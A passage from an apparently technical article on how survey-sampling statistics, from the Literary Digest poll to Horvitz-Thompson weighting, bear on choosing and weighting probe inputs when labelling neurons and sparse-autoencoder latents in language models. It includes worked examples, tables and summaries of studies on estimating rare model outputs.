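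A researcher who knows W but has no information about the omitted inputs can still bound the true match rate. B must lie between 0 and 1, so the true match rate in the example must lie between 0.63 and 0.93. The width of this range is always W. When W is large, the range is not much use, but the data don't justify a narrower one.

Uruguay's 2023 census shows that coverage error can occur even without sampling. The statistics office tried to count everybody but missed an estimated 10.3% of the population. In the capital, Montevideo, it missed about 18% of people in the poorest areas and 3% in the richest, according to Ferreira and Goyeneche (2026), in *Weighting a Census as a Non-Probability Sample*. The people it counted were older and better off than the country as a whole. The office tried filling the gaps with copies of records from similar households it had reached, but this hardly changed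 the estimates because the copies contained no information about the people who were missing.

### The *Literary Digest* poll

The best-known failure of this kind is a poll by the American magazine *Literary Digest* before the 1936 presidential election. The magazine had correctly predicted the previous five elections. It mailed about 10 million cards, mostly to people listed in telephone directories and car registers, and nearly 2.4 million came back. Its final count, which the website History Matters reproduces, gave the Republican Alfred Landon 57% of the two-party vote. President Franklin Roosevelt won the election with 62.5% of the two-party vote.

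The poll's error was 19.6 percentage points. A random sample of that size would have had a standard error of about 0.03 points.

The pollster George Gallup, whose own forecast had been much better, blamed the mailing list. In the middle of the Depression, people with cars and telephones were relatively rich, and the rich voted Republican. This became the textbook explanation, but in 1976 the statistician Maurice Bryson argued that the problem was probably who chose to reply. He had no data, but Gallup's organisation had collected some in a May 1937 survey, after a student named Don Cahalan persuaded it to ask about the *Digest* poll.

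Lusinchi (2012), in *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, reanalysed that survey after adjusting it to match known totals. About 54% of people who owned a car or a telephone had voted for Roosevelt, although those who owned both leaned towards Landon. Nearly a third of the Landon supporters on the mailing list returned their cards, compared with about a fifth of the Roosevelt supporters. The result is a split of the error into two parts:

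| Group | Roosevelt's share of the two-party vote |
|---|---|
| All voters | 62.5% |
| Everyone on the mailing list (estimate) | 56.6% |
| People who returned a card | 42.9% |

The mailing list accounts for 5.9 points of the error, and the difference between people who replied and people who did not accounts for the other 13.7. An earlier analysis of the same survey by the political scientist Peverill Squire attributed about 11 points to the list and 7 to the replies. The exact split is uncertain because it rests on 764 people who remembered receiving a card, and 64% of them said they had returned it, when the true figure was 24%. Lusinchi also had to assume that the correction for people who replied was right for people who didn't. In both analyses, Roosevelt would have been ahead if everyone on the list had replied.

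A probe set can miss relevant inputs because they were never in the sampling frame, or because researchers discarded or shortened them after drawing them. Researchers often remove duplicates, filter out some languages, or cut documents into short passages. If a unit responds to something that only becomes clear after several pages, novels cut into 32-token passages will not reveal it, even though the frame included the full novels. The list of omissions should therefore include whatever researchers removed after drawing the inputs.

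### Why 2.3 million people can be worth 400

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of a sample average. Take a population of N members, each with a value G. Let R be 1 for members whose values end up in the data and 0 for the rest, and let f be the fraction with R = 1. The error of the sample average turns out to be the covariance of R and G divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). This gives

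error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of G in the population, and ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation between a member's value and whether the sample includes that member. The formula holds however members got into the sample, as long as their recorded values are correct.

It is the coverage formula in another form. If A is the average of the recorded values and B is the average of the unrecorded ones, the error also equals (1 − f) × (A − B), but "unrecorded" now includes everyone missing for any reason, including chance.

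In a simple random sample, ρ is zero on average and typically about 1/√N in size, which is tiny for a large population. Without random sampling, nothing keeps it that small. To express the damage, Meng uses the effective sample size, which is the size of a simple random sample that would be equally accurate:

effective sample size ≈ f / ((1 − f) × ρ²).

Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. Meng roughly guesses that all the polls together reached up to 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. A large election survey from that year suggested that ρ was about −0.005 for supporting Donald Trump. With this ρ and f = 0.01, the effective sample size is about 400.

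We can check directly that such a small correlation leads to such a low number. If the population is evenly split and the polls record 9.5 of every 1,000 Trump supporters and 10.5 of every 1,000 other voters, ρ is about −0.005. Trump's share in the data is then 9.5/20, or 47.5%. This is 2.5 points too low, an error equal to the standard error of a random sample of 400 people. The usual formula for 2.3 million people would give a margin of error below 0.07 points, so anyone who relied on it would be very confident and wrong. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes us surer of a wrong answer.

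By the same measure, the *Literary Digest*'s replies gave an estimate as accurate as one from a random sample of about six voters. For the invented unit with a match rate of 0.69, recording every firing input in the frame would give an estimate about as accurate as one from five firing inputs drawn at random from the whole population.

Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because every member has R = 1. Meng could estimate it only after the election votes had been counted.

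In *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, Chooi (2026) repeated the analysis for the 2024 election with a survey of 60,000 people. The average ρ for Trump was −0.0030 after an adjustment for turnout, compared with −0.0045 in 2016. In Texas, 4,222 respondents were worth about 19, and in Wyoming 88 were worth about 17. These two figures include people who didn't vote, so part of the error comes from a mismatch between the frame (adults) and the target population (voters). The bias remained even though the survey company had chosen respondents who resembled a random sample of American adults in characteristics such as gender and race. Anyone who follows Ramaswamy and colleagues' advice could have the same problem, because a probe set can resemble the training data in its topics and languages and still differ from it in whatever the unit responds to.

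The effective sample size is a limited measure. *Big data, big problems*, a 2021 response to a study that applied Meng's formula to COVID-19 vaccination surveys, objects that the framework covers only errors in who is sampled, and that no single number can settle whether a survey is suitable for every purpose. A survey that gives a biased estimate of a level may still track how that level changes over time. Both points also apply to units. A language model that labels whether inputs have the concept will sometimes be wrong, and better sampling cannot remove this error. A biased probe set may still be good enough to show that a unit changed between two versions of a network, if the bias stayed about the same.

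Researchers should also check which effective sample size a paper reports. The more common version, from the statistician Leslie Kish, measures the precision lost through unequal weights. As *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out, it leaves out selection bias, so a badly biased sample can have a large effective sample size.

### Psychologists and their stimuli

Psychologists have long known that they need to choose participants carefully, but they were slower to apply the same thinking to the words, pictures and situations they presented to participants.

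Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who worked on perception, argued in the 1940s and 1950s that they should. Brunswik's method, representative design, means drawing stimuli at random from a person's environment, or making stimuli that preserve its properties, as Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, explain. In a study from 1944, Brunswik had someone interrupt a student at intervals during her daily life, on the street, in the laboratory and at home, and ask what was most conspicuous to her at that moment. Brunswik conceded that the resulting sample might not perfectly represent life, but considered it more varied than any laboratory design could be. It was still one student's life, of course. Hoffrage and Hertwig (2006), who describe the study, put the remaining problem in their title, *Which world should be represented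 in representative design?*

According to an essay from the Brunswik Society (2022), researchers may generalise only to the circumstances or objects they have sampled. McClelland (1999) objects in *Representative and Efficient Designs* that representative designs often need many cases to produce usable estimates. The same problem arises in testing units. To find out whether a unit responds to pets or only to dogs, a researcher needs text about cats, hamsters and wolves, and a random sample might contain very little of it. The researcher can answer that question much faster with inputs chosen for the purpose, but can't use them to estimate how often the unit's label will be right in ordinary text.

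Herbert Clark made a related, more statistical point in 1973, in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. (E. B. Coleman had raised it in 1964, as R-bloggers notes in a post on the subject.) Suppose that m people each respond to k words, and the researcher averages all the responses. If people, words and individual responses all vary independently, the variance of the average is

(variance between words)/k + (variance between people)/m + (leftover variance)/(k × m).

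Testing more people shrinks the last two terms and leaves the first unchanged. But psychologists commonly used tests that ignored the first term, in effect treating their 20 or so words as the whole language. A difference between two short lists of words could therefore be mistaken for a "significant" difference between two kinds of word. In simulations by Forster and Dickinson, ignoring one source of variation could, in extreme cases, make false positives at least ten times as common as intended. A test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% would then find a difference at least half the time when none existed.

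Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny showed in *Treating Stimuli as a Random Factor in Social Psychology* (2012) that the problem extends well beyond words. For example, social psychologists often show many participants the same few photographs of faces and then draw conclusions about faces in general. Judd, Westfall and Kenny recommended statistical models that treat both the participants and the stimuli as samples.

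A study of one unit in one network is a simpler case, because there are no participants. The network normally gives the same activation each time it processes the same input, so all the uncertainty comes from the choice of inputs. If the researcher treats the inputs as fixed, the unit's average activation on them is exact, but it describes only those inputs. That is sometimes enough, as when the researcher has run the entire vocabulary through the network and there are no other tokens to generalise to.

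Clark's correction and Brunswik's method address different errors. Clark's correction treats words as a random factor, which accounts for sampling error, assuming the words are a random draw from the population of interest. If the experimenter made up the words, the population is the words that this experimenter would think of, and no statistical model can extend the result to the rest of the language. The same applies to a researcher who writes 50 test sentences for a unit.

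### Where the comparison with surveys strains

Researchers can at least partly measure B, the average in the omitted part, because they can make new inputs. A researcher who suspects that a frame lacks Arabic poetry can find or write some, run it through the network and read the activations within seconds. Survey statisticians cannot create new respondents, and B is usually the hardest quantity for them to obtain.

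Invented inputs don't show how often such inputs occur in real use. They can show that a unit fires on Arabic poetry, but not how much of its firing in real use is due to Arabic poetry. They may also be unlike any the network will receive. Hogarth makes this objection to economics experiments that put people in abstract situations. He argues that the results can logically be generalised only to "abstract realities", which may have little to do with the situations people face.

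We can also never measure a unit's true match rate over all text, whereas the official count of about 45.6 million voters in 1936 showed how wrong the *Digest* had been. Meng's formula is awkward to use here because it needs a population size. If we keep adding possible inputs to the population while the probe set stays the same, f and the largest possible ρ both shrink towards zero, and a small ρ is no longer evidence that the data are good. The coverage formula is more useful because it needs only shares.

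A researcher still has to decide what share of the inputs each kind should make up. For user traffic, they can count how often each kind occurs over a chosen period, although the counts will go out of date. For hostile inputs, they have to choose the shares themselves, for example by giving equal weight to each of twelve kinds of attack. If the paper reports each kind separately, other researchers can recalculate the result using different shares. A complete claim might read: "In English conversations with this model in March, leaving out those longer than 8,000 tokens, 90% of the tokens on which this unit fired were about pets."

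## Drawing the probe set and deciding how large it must be

A researcher who knows which inputs a claim should cover must still choose which text to run through the network and which of the resulting activations to show the person or model that writes the label. Probe sets often contain millions of tokens because running text through the network takes little compute, but reading the results takes much more effort, so the labeller usually sees a few dozen short excerpts at most. The label may therefore rest on a small and unusual part of even a very large probe set.

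### What labelling pipelines show the labeller

OpenAI's project to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL set the pattern for choosing probe inputs. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), explains that OpenAI found GPT-4 wrote better labels from top-activating excerpts than from random ones. To score the labels, OpenAI also used a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts, because most neurons fire too rarely for a random sample to contain many firings.

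Delphi, an open-source library from the research group EleutherAI, shows the labeller a wider selection. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* and estimate that labelling a million SAE latents this way costs about $200. Neuronpedia hosts labels from several methods, but its own method uses only the top-activating tokens and texts.

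| Pipeline | Corpus | Text run through the network | What the labeller sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | WebText | 50,000 excerpts | The 20 excerpts with the highest activations |
| Delphi | RedPajama-v2 | 10 million tokens, in passages of 256 | 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, from across the activation range |
| Neuronpedia, for one GPT-2 SAE | OpenWebText | 3.1 million tokens, in passages of 128 | With its own method, top-activating texts, cut to 24 tokens around the maximum |

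Some tools from 2026 use more than a single list of examples. In many recent language models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, each of which can be positive or negative. *GLUScope* (2026) shows examples for all four combinations of signs and reports how often each occurs. A list of the highest activations could include at most two of these combinations, since the product is positive only when the signs match. *NeuronScope* (2026) separates the patterns that activate a polysemantic neuron and revises their labels after checking them against the neuron's activations. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), an AI agent proposes competing labels and writes new prompts to test them, which gave better labels than a single pass did.

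### What each choice of examples hides

Top-activating examples tend to produce short, specific labels that cover only part of what the unit responds to. For one latent, Paulo and colleagues' labelling model used the top examples to produce a label about buffers, things that separate or protect one thing from another. Examples from the whole activation range showed that the latent also fires on "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. A model predicting which passages activate the latent was right 74% of the time with the narrow label and 93% with the broader one.

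A larger corpus makes this problem worse. The top 20 excerpts are the highest 0.04% of 50,000 but the highest 0.0004% of 5 million, so the label describes a smaller part of the unit's behaviour. This may be one reason OpenAI's labels missed about half of the responses that Huang and colleagues checked.

A simple random sample of all inputs has the right proportions but contains very few firings. Most of the latents that Paulo and colleagues studied fire in less than 0.1% of the text. For a latent that fires on one token in 100,000, a researcher would need about 4 million random tokens to collect 40 firings.

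The researcher can instead run a large corpus and draw at random from the inputs on which the unit fired, then calculate how much the sample might have missed. If 40 inputs drawn this way are all about pets, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 7% of the inputs that make the unit fire in that corpus are about anything else. (The calculation is the same as for a silent unit, explained below.) We can't calculate such a limit from 40 top-activating examples, however similar they look, because they aren't a random sample.

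Weakly activating examples can also make a pattern harder for the labeller to find. For another latent, the top examples led to a label about food and leftovers, which was 89% accurate. Examples from the whole activation range led to a vague label about words next to prepositions and articles, which was 54% accurate, barely better than guessing.

OpenAI's mixture of top-activating and random excerpts omits most intermediate activations. Random excerpts seldom activate a neuron, so the mixture consists largely of very strong activations and zeros, and a label that fits only the strongest activations can still score well. Paulo and colleagues note that the mixture is biased, and that researchers use it because scoring hundreds of examples per unit would be expensive.

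Researchers labelled more than 500 latents using several ways of choosing examples, then tested each label on 100 silent examples and 100 firing examples, ten from each tenth of the activation distribution. Labels based on random firings scored about the same as labels based on equal numbers of firings from each part of the range, and both scored higher on average than labels based on only the strongest firings. The strongest-only labels were better at ruling out silent examples but missed more of the weak firings.

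None of these methods guarantees that the sample includes every language or type of document in the target population. A researcher can ensure this by dividing the population by source, language, format or topic into groups, called strata, and sampling from each. Few pipelines do this. Most of the pipelines in Feldhus and Kopf's survey use a single corpus, although one from 2024 combined chatbot conversations with web pages. Stratifying prevents only the omissions that the researcher has thought of.

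### Labels for weaker activations

NetDissect, which labelled neuron 257 "bus" on one photo collection and "tent" on another, looks only at the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) extended this approach to the rest of the range in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. For each unit in the last layer of an image classifier, they clustered the nonzero activations into five ranges and searched for the best label for each range, allowing combinations of up to three concepts, such as "black or blue or grey".

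| Activation range | Units with an unspecialised label | Average IoU of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 93% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 37% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1% | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0% | 0.10 |
| 5 (highest) | 0% | 0.09 |

An unspecialised label is one that the method also produces for an untrained network, usually a list of colours or very common things such as sky. Nearly every unit had an unspecialised label in the lowest activation range. These labels also had the highest IoU, because they cover so much of every image that they overlap with almost anything. A researcher who compared only the scores would wrongly conclude that the weakest activations were the best understood.

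The unspecialised activations are the ones near zero, which are not always the lowest. In a second network, whose activations could be negative, the values near zero fell in the middle range, where 95% of units had an unspecialised label. Weak activations therefore often seem to carry little specific information, though they may track something missing from the list of concepts.

La Rosa and colleagues found two patterns in how units respond across their range of activations. Some units respond to more specific versions of one thing as the activation rises. Unit 455, for example, responds to streets in increasingly specific settings. Other units respond to unrelated things in different parts of the range. Unit 368's labels include windmills, closets and amusement parks, and someone who saw only its top activations would miss some of these.

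La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85% of 128 units to be polysemantic over the full range of activations, compared with 31% in an earlier study that used only the highest activations. Having five labels per unit instead of one could account for most of the increase, so it doesn't necessarily mean that weaker activations are more mixed. If each of the five activation ranges independently had a 31% chance of containing unrelated concepts, 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%, of units would count as polysemantic. However, a unit's ranges are not really independent, and La Rosa and colleagues warn that the judgements are subjective.

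### How many inputs to take from each stratum

Suppose that a latent's firing inputs fall into three activation ranges, and a researcher can afford to have 200 of them checked for the concept. The aim is to estimate the match rate over all firings. If range h contains a share Wₕ of the firings and has a match rate pₕ, the overall match rate is the sum of Wₕpₕ. Checking nₕ random inputs from each range gives an estimate with variance

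W₁²S₁²/n₁ + W₂²S₂²/n₂ + W₃²S₃²/n₃.

Here Sₕ is the standard deviation within the range, which for a yes-or-no property is √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)).

Checking one more input from range h reduces the variance by about Wₕ²Sₕ²/nₕ². If this reduction were larger in one range than in another, the researcher could lower the variance further by moving an input from the second range to the first. At the best allocation the reductions are equal, so nₕ must be proportional to WₕSₕ, which means checking more inputs from ranges that are large or internally varied. The statistician Jerzy Neyman published this rule in 1934.

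| Range | Share of firings | Match rate | Standard deviation | Share × standard deviation | Inputs in proportion to share | Neyman's allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.400 | 160 | 178 |
| Middle | 15% | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.045 | 30 | 20 |
| High | 5% | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 10 | 2 |

The true match rate in this example is 0.58, but someone who checked only the high range would estimate 0.99. Neyman's allocation puts 89% of the inputs in the low range, where the outcome is least certain.

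Neyman's allocation has a standard error of 0.032, slightly better than 0.033 for proportional allocation and 0.035 for a simple random sample of firings. Taking a third of the inputs from each range is considerably worse, at 0.049, because it takes too many inputs from the small ranges. The tenths that Paulo and colleagues used don't have this problem, because each contains the same number of firings. When the number of inputs from each range isn't proportional to its size, the researcher also has to weight the results. Without weights, taking a third from each range would give an average of about 0.80.

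The gain can be larger when the strata are sources of text and the aim is to estimate how often a unit fires. If the unit fires on a small fraction p of inputs, the standard deviation of its firing indicator (1 if it fires, 0 if not) is about √p. If a unit fires 100 times as often in Arabic as in English, then under Neyman's rule we sample ten times as large a fraction of the Arabic text as of the English text.

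A researcher has to estimate the standard deviations from a small pilot sample, which is risky for rare kinds of input. If the unit doesn't fire on any of the pilot's 50 Arabic tokens, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the rule assigns no further inputs to Arabic. The allocation also suits only the quantity the researcher calculated it for. Two inputs from the high range are enough to estimate the overall match rate, but far too few to discover that the unit's strongest activations have two meanings. A sensible design therefore sets a minimum number of inputs for every stratum and divides the rest by Neyman's rule.

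### Tokens from the same document

These calculations assume independent inputs, but tokens from the same document are usually related. If a unit for chess notation fires on one token of a document, it will probably fire on many others. We therefore learn much less about how often the unit fires from a thousand tokens of one chess article than from a thousand tokens taken from different documents.

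Record 1 for each token on which the unit fires and 0 for the rest. Let σ² be the variance of these values, and let ρ be the correlation between two tokens from the same document. The average over m tokens from one document has variance

σ²/m + ((m − 1)/m) × ρσ² = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the tokens were independent, the variance would be σ²/m, so the correlation multiplies it by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. This factor is called the design effect, and the effective sample size is the number of tokens divided by it. With 128 tokens per document and a correlation of 0.15, the design effect is about 20, so 3.1 million tokens are equivalent to about 157,000 independent ones.

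The design effect differs between units. It might be close to 1 for a unit that fires on commas, since commas are spread fairly evenly over documents, but it would be much larger for a unit that fires on chess or Arabic. The number of tokens alone therefore doesn't show how much evidence a probe set provides about a given unit. The number of documents matters at least as much. Passages from the same book are also related, so researchers should count them as one document.

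Taking short passages from many documents reduces the design effect but hides units that depend on long contexts. Paulo and colleagues ran RedPajama text through Gemma 2 9B and an SAE with about 131,000 latents. With passages of 256 tokens, 15% of the latents never fired. That share fell to 5% with passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE.

### When the unit never fires

If a unit does not fire on any of n independent inputs, its firing rate in the population may still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no firings is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that is reasonably compatible with the result is the one for which this chance is 5%:

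(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result, called the rule of three, means that with 95% confidence the firing rate is at most about 3/n.

Two million tokens, roughly the amount that *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* drew from the Pile, give an upper bound of 1.5 firings per million tokens if the tokens are independent. In a service that processes a billion tokens a day, the unit could then fire up to 1,500 times a day. A design effect of 20 raises that limit to 30,000.

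The next table shows the rule applied to the 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each that Neuronpedia used as the probe set for the GPT-2 SAE. Each passage counts as a separate document.

| Correlation within a passage | Design effect | Effective number of tokens | Upper bound for a silent unit, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.1 million | 1 |
| 0.01 | 2.3 | 1.4 million | 2 |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 430,000 | 7 |
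| 0.15 | 20 | 157,000 | 19 |
| 1 | 128 | 24,576 | 122 |

A researcher can't estimate the correlation for a silent unit, because all its recorded values are zero. They can borrow a value from similar units that do fire, but it is more cautious to use the last row, which amounts to counting passages instead of tokens. If the unit fires in none of the sampled passages, it fires in at most about 3/24,576 of all such passages. Its firing rate per token can't be higher than that, even if it fires on every token of the passages where it fires.

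The rule also makes some earlier evidence look weaker. Van der Ben and colleagues found that 26% of the Pythia latents were inactive in at least one of three other corpora, but each sample contained only 320,000 tokens. Even if those tokens were independent, a latent that was silent in a sample could still fire about nine times per million tokens in that corpus.

The bound applies to one unit chosen in advance. If all 131,000 latents in the Gemma SAE fired on 0.3 tokens per million, about 6,500 of them would be silent in a sample of 10 million independent tokens by chance. For a bound that holds for every latent at once with 95% confidence, the researcher has to replace the 3 in the formula with ln(131,000/0.05), or about 15.

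It also applies only to the sampling frame. In the RedPajama sample, 15% of the Gemma latents were silent, but only 1% were silent in passages of the same length from the Pile, which is closer to the training data. Many of the silent latents therefore responded to something in the Pile that was rare or absent in the RedPajama sample. Larger SAEs also seem to need larger probe sets. In the RedPajama sample, 30% of the latents in the 131,000-latent SAE fired fewer than 200 times, compared with about 10% in a 16,000-latent SAE. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger SAE had learned more dataset-specific latents.

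### Probabilities too small to sample

To show that a unit fires at most once in a billion tokens, a researcher would need 3 billion independent tokens on which it does not fire. Several teams have looked for ways to estimate such small probabilities with much less computation. They studied rare outputs of language models rather than internal units, but the problem is similar because a unit also fires when a number computed from the input crosses a threshold.

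One approach is importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the event is common, and corrects for the change. Suppose an event happens exactly when the input contains a certain word, which appears in one input in a million. We could draw inputs so that half of them contain the word. Inputs with the word would then be 500,000 times as common as they were originally, so we would count each one as 1/500,000 of an event. The average would be ½ × 1/500,000, or one in a million, which is correct. In general, if p(x) is an input's original probability and q(x) its new one, each event counts as p(x)/q(x).

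Wu and Hilton (2024) tested this approach on very small language models with one, two and four layers in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how often a model's top prediction was a particular token, choosing tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They established the true rates by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. They allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

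Two of their methods used importance sampling, guided by the model's gradients toward input tokens that would make the event more likely. One adjusted each input position separately and worked better on the smaller models. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk, which let it find combinations of tokens, and worked better on the larger models.

They also tried extrapolating from activations, without looking for inputs that cause the event. Their best method of this kind splits each of the 65,536 recorded activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, giving about 4.3 billion artificial activations. It counts how many of these would produce the target token. On average, importance sampling was more accurate than this method, and both were better than ordinary sampling.

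In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) examined the failures more closely on the same benchmark. For the rarest events, importance sampling often found no input that produced the event, so it estimated the probability as zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. The extrapolation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. It treats the two parts of each activation as independent, when they are only uncorrelated.

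Parulekar and Liu's own method works in stages. It starts with a large set of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats with a higher threshold. If one in ten passes at each of six stages, the estimate is one in a million. The new method had less bias than the extrapolation method, but its errors varied more from token to token. When the scoring punished underestimates heavily, the older method's habit of overestimating gave it the better score. For all the methods, the spread of errors between tokens was large, between 0.6 and 3.1 powers of ten, which is a factor of about 4 to more than 1,000. (The "true" values are uncertain too. An event with a probability of one in a billion would occur only about four times in 4.3 billion samples.)

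These methods are hard to apply to ordinary text. Importance sampling requires the original probability of each input. Wu and Hilton could calculate it because they drew every token independently, which produces strings of unrelated words. Nobody knows the probability of a real conversation, but a researcher could instead use text generated by a language model, since its probabilities are available. Methods that work with activations don't need these probabilities, but they may count activations that no text could produce. No one has tested any of this on models of a modern size.

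Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did use larger models, with up to 14 billion parameters, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*.

Angell and colleagues asked how likely a chatbot is to give a harmful answer to a fixed request. They sampled from a version of the model that they had pushed towards harmful answers, then corrected for the change. This matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Their method deals with randomness in the model's answers, whereas a unit's activation on a fixed input doesn't vary, but it could still help with units that fire on text the model has written. They also found that harmless-looking changes to the wording of a request could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to others.

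Another approach is to forecast the extremes of a large sample from those of a small one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability p that each query leads to a harmful output and converted it to a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the highest score should rise by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in queries. If the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 0.0006 and the riskiest of 1,000 has 0.011, their scores are about −2.0 and −1.5. The forecast for 10,000 queries is −1.0, or a probability of 0.066. In practice, Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest scores.

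When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. Because each forecast depends on only ten queries, it can change considerably with the sample. They also drew the small and large samples from the same distribution, so their results don't show how accurate the forecasts would be if users began to ask for different things.

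A researcher could try something similar with an SAE latent that never fired on the probe set. Before the SAE replaces negative values with zero, each input has a value showing how close it came to making the latent fire, and the researcher could extrapolate from the highest of these values to a larger sample. None of these four studies tested this on internal units. It would probably work best if the inputs that make the latent fire are stronger versions of ones already in the probe set. If the latent fires only on a particular password, ordinary text might never come close to the threshold, and the forecast would be far too low.

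## Weighting the sample back to the population

Suppose a unit fires on 1% of inputs, and a researcher checks 100 inputs where it fires and 100 where it is silent. The unit then fires on half the sample. This is a sensible way to learn about both groups, but any proportion calculated across both will be wrong unless the researcher corrects for the unequal sampling. The usual correction weights each input by the inverse of its chance of entering the sample.

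### Dividing by the inclusion probability

Suppose we want to know how many inputs in a population have a concept. Let yᵢ be 1 if input i has the concept and 0 if it does not, and let πᵢ be its inclusion probability. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, proposed dividing each sampled value by its inclusion probability and adding up the results:

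estimated total = Σ yᵢ/πᵢ, summed over the sample.

An input with a 1 in 50 chance of entering the sample counts as 50 inputs, itself and 49 others that stayed out.

This estimator is unbiased: its average over all the samples the design could produce equals the true total. Let δᵢ be 1 if input i enters the sample and 0 if it does not. The estimate is then the sum of δᵢyᵢ/πᵢ over the whole population. The average of δᵢ is the inclusion probability πᵢ, so the average of the estimate is the sum of πᵢyᵢ/πᵢ, which is the sum of yᵢ. The proof assumes nothing about y, but the researcher has to know the inclusion probabilities of the sampled inputs, and every input in the population must have a probability above zero. De Waal and Scholtus (2023), in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years*, credit this result with encouraging statisticians to develop designs with unequal probabilities.

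An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. The textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* points out that in a sample of fixed size, the variance would be zero if the inclusion probabilities were proportional to y, since every term in the sum would then be the same. Statisticians don't know y in advance, so they use a related quantity that they do know. Probabilities that suit one variable may suit another badly, so a probe set drawn to study a unit that responds to Arabic may give very imprecise estimates for one that responds to chess, even with correct weights.

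To turn the total into an average, we divide it by the population size. If we don't know the size, or know the probabilities only up to a constant factor, we can divide by the sum of the weights instead:

estimated average = Σ (yᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ (1/πᵢ).

The self-normalised average, also called the Hájek estimator, divides the weighted sum by the total of the weights. It has a small bias because both quantities vary with the sample, but the bias shrinks as the sample grows. If every sampled input has the concept, this average is exactly 1, whereas dividing by the population size could give 0.8 or 1.3, because the weights can add up to less or more than that size.

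### One sample, two sensitivities

In a hypothetical corpus of 1,000,000 inputs, 10,000 make a unit fire. A researcher checks 100 random firing inputs and 100 random silent ones for the concept.

| | Firing inputs | Silent inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the corpus | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Number checked | 100 | 100 |
| Inclusion probability | 1 in 100 | 1 in 9,900 |
| Weight | 100 | 9,900 |
| Checked inputs with the concept | 90 | 2 |
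| Estimated number with the concept | 9,000 | 19,800 |

The unweighted sensitivity is 90/(90 + 2), or 0.98, so the unit seems to respond to nearly every input with the concept. Weighting lowers the sensitivity to 9,000/(9,000 + 19,800), or 0.31, which means the unit misses more than two thirds of those inputs. The match rate is 0.90 either way, because it involves only inputs that make the unit fire, and these all have the same weight.

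The unweighted figure is correct for an artificial population in which the unit fires half the time. Tests with equal numbers of firing and silent examples are common (Paulo and colleagues used 100 of each) and can be a fair way to compare labels, but they don't measure how much of a concept the unit detects in ordinary text.

The weighted figure is very uncertain because it depends on just two of the 100 sampled silent inputs. A 95% confidence interval for a share of 2 in 100 runs from about 0.24% to 7.0%, or between 2,400 and 69,700 of all the silent inputs. The sensitivity could therefore be from about 0.11 to 0.79, even if we treat the 9,000 as exact. Labelling errors matter just as much. If the researcher had marked one of the two inputs by mistake, the corrected estimate would be 0.48, and if both were mistakes it would be 1.

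### How much precision the weights cost

Kish's formula for the effective sample size is

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

In the example, the 200 checked inputs are worth about 102 equally weighted ones (1,000,000² / (100 × 100² + 100 × 9,900²)), because the firing inputs carry only 1% of the total weight.

The formula assumes the values are unrelated to the weights, which is false here, so the real precision depends on what we estimate. For the match rate, a simple random sample would need about 10,000 inputs to include 100 firing ones. For sensitivity, it would need about 330. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) explains that random samples estimate sensitivity poorly because only the inputs with the concept count towards the effective sample size. In this corpus, a random sample of 1,000 inputs would contain about 29 of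 them.

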